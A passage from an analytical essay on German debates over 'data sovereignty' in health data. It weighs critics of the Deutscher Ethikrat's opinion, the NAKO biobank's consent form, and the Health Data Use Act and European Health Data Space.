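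A right to object therefore falls short of controllability "throughout" processing. Meta could come closer by asking users before training, recording which data went into which model, and applying later objections to every new version. Even then, a user who changed her mind would have to wait for the old model to go out of use.

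## What do critics object to, and do the replies succeed?

Few critics of data sovereignty have argued with Dabrock himself. Some objected to the Council's opinion, some to data trustees, and others to how politicians were using the term. These objections need separate replies, because a good defence of the Council's opinion does not justify a ministry's use of the same term for something else.

### Less protection for the sake of research and industry

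Christiane Fischer, who ran the independent doctors' initiative MEZIS, was the only member of the Deutscher Ethikrat to dissent from its opinion. Her dissent, printed after the recommendations, starts from medical ethics. Doctors must put avoiding harm to the individual patient first, and Fischer wanted the same priority for data. She saw potential in big data, for example in showing how social conditions affect health, but she wanted to confirm and extend purpose limitation and data minimisation, which the majority called dysfunctional in places. In her view, Germany's problem was less a shortage of rules than a massive failure to enforce them.

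She set her own demands against the majority's recommendations:

- Patients would keep their data on storage media of their own, perhaps with an encrypted copy at their family doctor's, and no central server would hold them.
- People would own the data about them and could exclude everyone else.
- Cascading consent would go, because one of its options is broad consent.
- People could donate data to research only for a specific purpose.
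- Systems would have to delete personal data on request, without exceptions.
- Binding law with criminal penalties would take the place of self-regulation.

Fischer called it naive to rely on the industry's own controls. She pointed to the credit agency Equifax, where a breach in 2017 affected 143 million customers, and to the American health insurer Anthem, from which hackers took the data of 80 million people. These cases are good evidence against trusting companies to supervise themselves. They are less relevant to purpose limitation, since hackers ignore limits on how data may be used, but they do support data minimisation, because a breach exposes less data when a company stores less.

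The journalist Görlitzer (2017) made a similar charge in *Im Interesse der Forschung*, an article for BIOSKOP, a journal critical of biomedical research. He wrote that the opinion aimed to change data protection law largely in the interest of medical research. He objected most to the Council's wish to link existing records with new data, because patients had disclosed some of the information in those records in confidence before anyone talked about big data. He also compared data donation to a blank cheque, because donors can't know which studies they are supporting. He mentioned cascading consent as the Council's alternative but was not sure how it would work.

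On the day the opinion appeared, the industry association Bitkom (2017) welcomed the Council's recognition of big data's potential and called for Germany to seize the opportunities in medicine. It added that protecting sensitive health data was essential, and reported that 75 per cent of Germans would provide their own health data for research. Its statement did not mention strict liability, deletion or data agents, the proposals that would cost companies most. Bitkom's response shows that industry found something useful in the opinion, but not that the Council wrote it for industry.

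The Council had already replied in its opinion. It did not want to give up data protection or lower its general level, and it wanted to raise standards in the app market towards those of medicine. It thought that demanding strict data minimisation was misleading, because nobody could apply the rule consistently to big data, so it would give people no extra protection. It acknowledged that data protection authorities needed more money and staff, but did not think this would be enough while they used the old instruments.

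This reply explains the Council's intentions better than it addresses the likely effects. Authorities and courts can enforce purpose limitation, but for commercial products the Council preferred voluntary measures for as long as possible. If legislators loosened purpose limitation first and then waited to see whether these measures worked, protection would fall in the meantime. The Council did want enforceable sanctions against discrimination. Strict liability would have narrowed the gap in protection further, but the Council only asked legislators to consider it.

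Fischer's alternative has a serious problem too. She demanded anonymisation that makes re-identification impossible, and said researchers must otherwise do without big data. Nobody can guarantee this for a genome, so her condition would rule out much of the research whose potential she acknowledged. Ownership doesn't solve the problem either, because a genome reveals something about the owner's relatives, who would presumably want a say too.

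### Control as a burden

Fischer wanted people to have more control over their data. In *Datenschutz*, a paper for a series by the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, Jörg Pohle (2022) doubted that individual control protects people at all. He addressed data trustees and the belief behind them, that data protection means letting individuals steer flows of data. He listed "Datensouveränität" among the labels for that belief and thought its main function was rhetorical. He did not mention Dabrock or the Council.

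Pohle explains the problem by comparing it to food regulation. Food law bans some ingredients, requires approval for certain others, makes producers prove that they comply and lets authorities inspect them. If producers could instead use any ingredient as long as they listed it on the label, shoppers would need "food literacy" to avoid poisoning themselves, and a market in advice would develop. People would tell shoppers who fell ill that they should have read the label. Sociologists call this shift "responsibilisation", in which individuals become responsible for a task without receiving the power or means to carry it out.

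Pohle prefers an approach that German scholars developed in the 1970s. They saw data processing as a form of power and wanted to bind organisations much as a constitution binds the state. Organisations would have duties regardless of what the people concerned know or want, and an outside authority would check compliance. He reads the GDPR as mostly belonging to this tradition, even though public debate focuses on individual rights. His criticism also applies to informational self-determination, because the Constitutional Court did not explain in 1983 whether an individual's power to decide protects anyone.

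In his view, trustees do not fix this weakness, because they can exercise only the rights that people transfer to them. The GDPR does not entitle people to learn what risks a company's processing creates or which safeguards it has chosen, or to inspect its systems, so a trustee acting for them knows no more than they do. A single trustee for all kinds of data would be too general to deal with specific risks, while specialised trustees would leave people dealing with many trustees instead of many companies. Trustees may also pursue their own interests, especially if someone pays them to make more data available.

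Dabrock's automatic trustee is vulnerable to this criticism. It can send thousands of objections in a second, but it has no authority to inspect the company that rejects them. The Council's own recommendation on trustees is less vulnerable. The Council wanted bodies such as non-profit foundations to hold data so that the people using the data need not receive them directly. This resembles the trustees of the 1970s, which separated researchers from the holders of data and helped with safeguards such as anonymisation. Pohle mainly criticises newer models, which are designed to collect consent and ease the flow of data.

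The Deutscher Ethikrat can also reply that it gave organisations the primary duty, with the state as backstop, and that it criticised notice and consent for much the same reason as Pohle. But it advised individuals to encrypt their data in some cases, secure their wireless networks and switch their devices off regularly. Like food literacy, this advice seems to make individuals responsible for protecting themselves.

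The Council's preference for self-regulation is a more serious difficulty. Detailed legal rules would come only once there was demonstrably a significant problem that self-regulation could not solve, so someone has to suffer that problem first. The GDPR's duties give people some protection in the meantime, but the Council's reply works only if the state notices failures quickly and acts on them.

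Pohle's food comparison is not quite conclusive, though. A poisonous ingredient is bad for everybody, whereas reasonable people disagree about whether to give their records to a cancer study. A law can forbid abusive uses and still leave that decision to them. Malte Engeler, a judge whom Pohle cites with approval, offers a better comparison in labour law. Employees can choose their jobs, but they cannot agree to work unlimited hours. Individual control over data similarly makes sense as a choice among uses that are already tolerable. The Council relied too much on voluntary measures to make them tolerable.

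### A word with too many meanings

The term also had a political history. In 2016 the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs declared that avoiding data collection could no longer be the guiding principle, and proposed data security and individual "data sovereignty" instead. The philosopher Petra Gehring traced this history in *Datensouveränität: Positionen zur Debatte* (2022), a collection she edited with Augsberg. It shares its main title with the 2021 book he wrote with Dabrock and others.

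In 2017, Germany's data protection authorities objected that the term "data sovereignty" suggests absolute rule over one's own data, which the law grants at most in the innermost area of private life. They also suspected that politicians were using the term to turn data into a purely economic quantity and to disguise cuts in data protection. In their view, if data sovereignty meant a property-like right to exploit data, it could supplement informational self-determination but never replace it. Marit Hansen, a data protection commissioner, later called the term a battle cry for "different (= less)" data protection.

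These objections concern the term and the ministry's use of it. The Council can answer each of the authorities' main points, because it rejected ownership, kept the constitutional right and said that sovereignty is never absolute. But it chose a word that was already in dispute. Gehring observed that the Council adopted the idea cautiously, without mentioning that dispute, and moved it rhetorically closer to informational self-determination. She added that it avoided talk of property-like rights and economic gain while still hinting at the value of data to individuals and society. Defining the word on page 252 of a long opinion can't ensure that people understand it the same way when a minister uses it.

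Gehring wanted to keep the term "data sovereignty" but separate it from "digital sovereignty". In Germany, data sovereignty began mainly as a claim about individuals and their data, while digital sovereignty first meant digital skills and later the independence of Germany and Europe. The federal government's 2021 data strategy shows why the distinction is necessary. Gehring counted 33 uses of "sovereign" and "sovereignty" in it. The strategy put independence from cloud providers under data sovereignty, and its definitions of the two terms were similar enough to swap.

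Some critics also conflate data sovereignty with digital sovereignty. The political scientist Thorsten Thiel and his co-author Julia Pohle warned that calls for digital sovereignty favour centralisation and state power. Gehring replied that they treat data sovereignty as a mere offshoot of digital sovereignty. She thought the word appeals to many Germans because they feel powerless online and want a say, not because they want a stronger nation-state. This is plausible, but she offered it as an interpretation and did not test it with a survey.

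Augsberg and Gehring defended the ambiguity in their introduction. They found the term interesting precisely because people disagree about it. They argued that an open term can help restart a stalled debate and allows different rules for different areas, whereas "ownership" brings fixed legal consequences. They added that nobody should use data sovereignty to deny the legitimacy of existing safeguards wholesale. Other contributors also found the term compatible with existing law. Kevin Ferber thought the constitutional right could be interpreted as data sovereignty, and Anne Riechert stressed the flexibility that data protection law already has.

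This is convincing as a defence of a debate, and it probably explains why lawyers, economists and theologians could all contribute to one book. It works much less well for legislation. A company that has to build a deletion function needs to know what it must delete, and a patient needs to know what she can refuse. Open terms also tend to favour whoever has the power to decide what they mean. Augsberg had also helped write the Council's opinion, so he was partly defending his own vocabulary. The Council did better when it defined the term and linked it to particular tools.

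### The biobank that carried on as before

A clear proposal can still fail if nobody has to follow it. The Council's consent model should have mattered most at the National Cohort (NAKO), Germany's largest biobank. NAKO set out to collect data and samples from 200,000 people and keep them for 20 to 30 years for research on common illnesses such as cancer, diabetes and depression.

Wolfgang Linder, a lawyer and former deputy data protection commissioner of Bremen, argued that it made no difference. In *Deutscher Ethikrat contra NAKO-Gesundheitsstudie?*, written for the civil rights organisation Grundrechtekomitee in January 2018, he examined the NAKO health study's consent form. To be examined, participants had to agree that their data could be used without asking them again. They also had to transfer ownership of their samples to the association that runs the study. The data could be used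 for any health research in the public interest, including projects with partners who also had commercial aims.

Linder was criticizing NAKO, not data sovereignty. He used the Council's opinion in support, because cascading consent would have given participants the choice that the form denied them. He went further than the Council by claiming that the law already required something similar. The GDPR recital that permits consent to whole areas of research also says that people should have the opportunity to consent only to certain areas or parts of projects. Linder reasoned that if nobody knows these areas at the start, participants must be able to narrow their consent later. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding, and this one adds that the choice extends only as far as the intended purpose allows.

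Officials disagreed as well. Berlin's data protection commissioner had asked for a procedure that would let participants decide on later projects, but the federal commissioner called this unrealistic in 2015. Linder reported in BIOSKOP's *Informierte Einwilligung?* (2019) that Klaus Berger, head of NAKO's study centre in Münster, had told a newspaper that dynamic consent was "illusory" in a study of 200,000 people. Someone pointed out to the Council that this contradicted its opinion, and the Council decided not to respond.

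The same campaigner wrote both articles, which give NAKO's side only briefly. Berger's objection has some force, since asking participants repeatedly costs money and may lead some to drop out. But NAKO was planning an online portal to tell participants about research projects afterwards, so reaching 200,000 people was evidently not the obstacle. Nils Hoppe, a lawyer who spoke at the Council's 2015 conference, had suggested another reason, which is that samples and data are a biobank's capital and are worth less if outsiders have a right of control over them.

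The Council's opinion partly supported NAKO's approach. Cascading consent may include broad consent as one option, and the Council also recommended data donation without a narrow purpose. But NAKO made broad consent the only option, which conflicts with the Council's model. This explains how Görlitzer could see the opinion as a licence for biobanks and Linder could see it as an argument against them.

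The Council cannot enforce its recommendations, so it is hardly to blame for NAKO's consent form. But it could have said publicly that the form did not fit its model. Its silence made it easier for others to praise data sovereignty without changing their practice.

### Consent, objection and permission by law

Legislators have since chosen a different approach for much of the secondary use of health data, meaning use for purposes other than treating the patient. Germany's Health Data Use Act (Gesundheitsdatennutzungsgesetz), in force since March 2024, allows hospitals and medical practices to use the treatment data they already hold for their own research, quality assurance and statistics without consent. They must inform the public about these uses and generally may not pass the data to third parties.

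A national research data centre also receives pseudonymised billing data on everyone with statutory health insurance. Insured people had no right to object to this before the 2024 act, and the act did not change that. The act provides for data from electronic patient records to go to the centre too, unless the patient objects. Health insurers may also search their own data for signs of serious risks such as cancer and warn the people concerned, unless those people have objected. The Council had discussed a similar case, unrequested health warnings from social networks and search engines, and thought it safer for providers to obtain consent first.

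The European Health Data Space, a European Union regulation, entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from March 2029. Researchers, companies and public bodies will be able to apply to a national authority for access to health data, including data from wellness apps. If the authority grants a permit, they will analyse the data in a secure environment. People can object to this use of their data at any time without giving a reason, but member states may override the objection for certain purposes in the public interest. Member states may also add stricter safeguards for genetic data, biobanks and wellness apps.

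The Council's model has the opposite default, opt-in consent. The Council had admitted that a strict consent requirement can distort results. The new laws reduce that distortion, but they depend on people knowing that they can object. Anyone who has never heard of the research data centre will not object to it, just as many Facebook users never objected to Meta's AI training.

The laws are stricter about the use of data than this default suggests. The European regulation prohibits anyone who obtains data through the system from using them to raise insurance premiums, make decisions about job offers or advertise. The German act makes certain breaches of confidentiality a crime. These are the kinds of limits Fischer and Pohle wanted, and they fit the Council's view that regulators should look at how someone uses data. The similarity doesn't show that Fischer, Pohle or the Council influenced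 the legislation.

The European regulation gives the patient much less choice than cascading consent, however. Cascading consent would let her support heart research at a university and refuse a drug company's project. The regulation guarantees her a general right to object but does not oblige member states to let her choose between projects.
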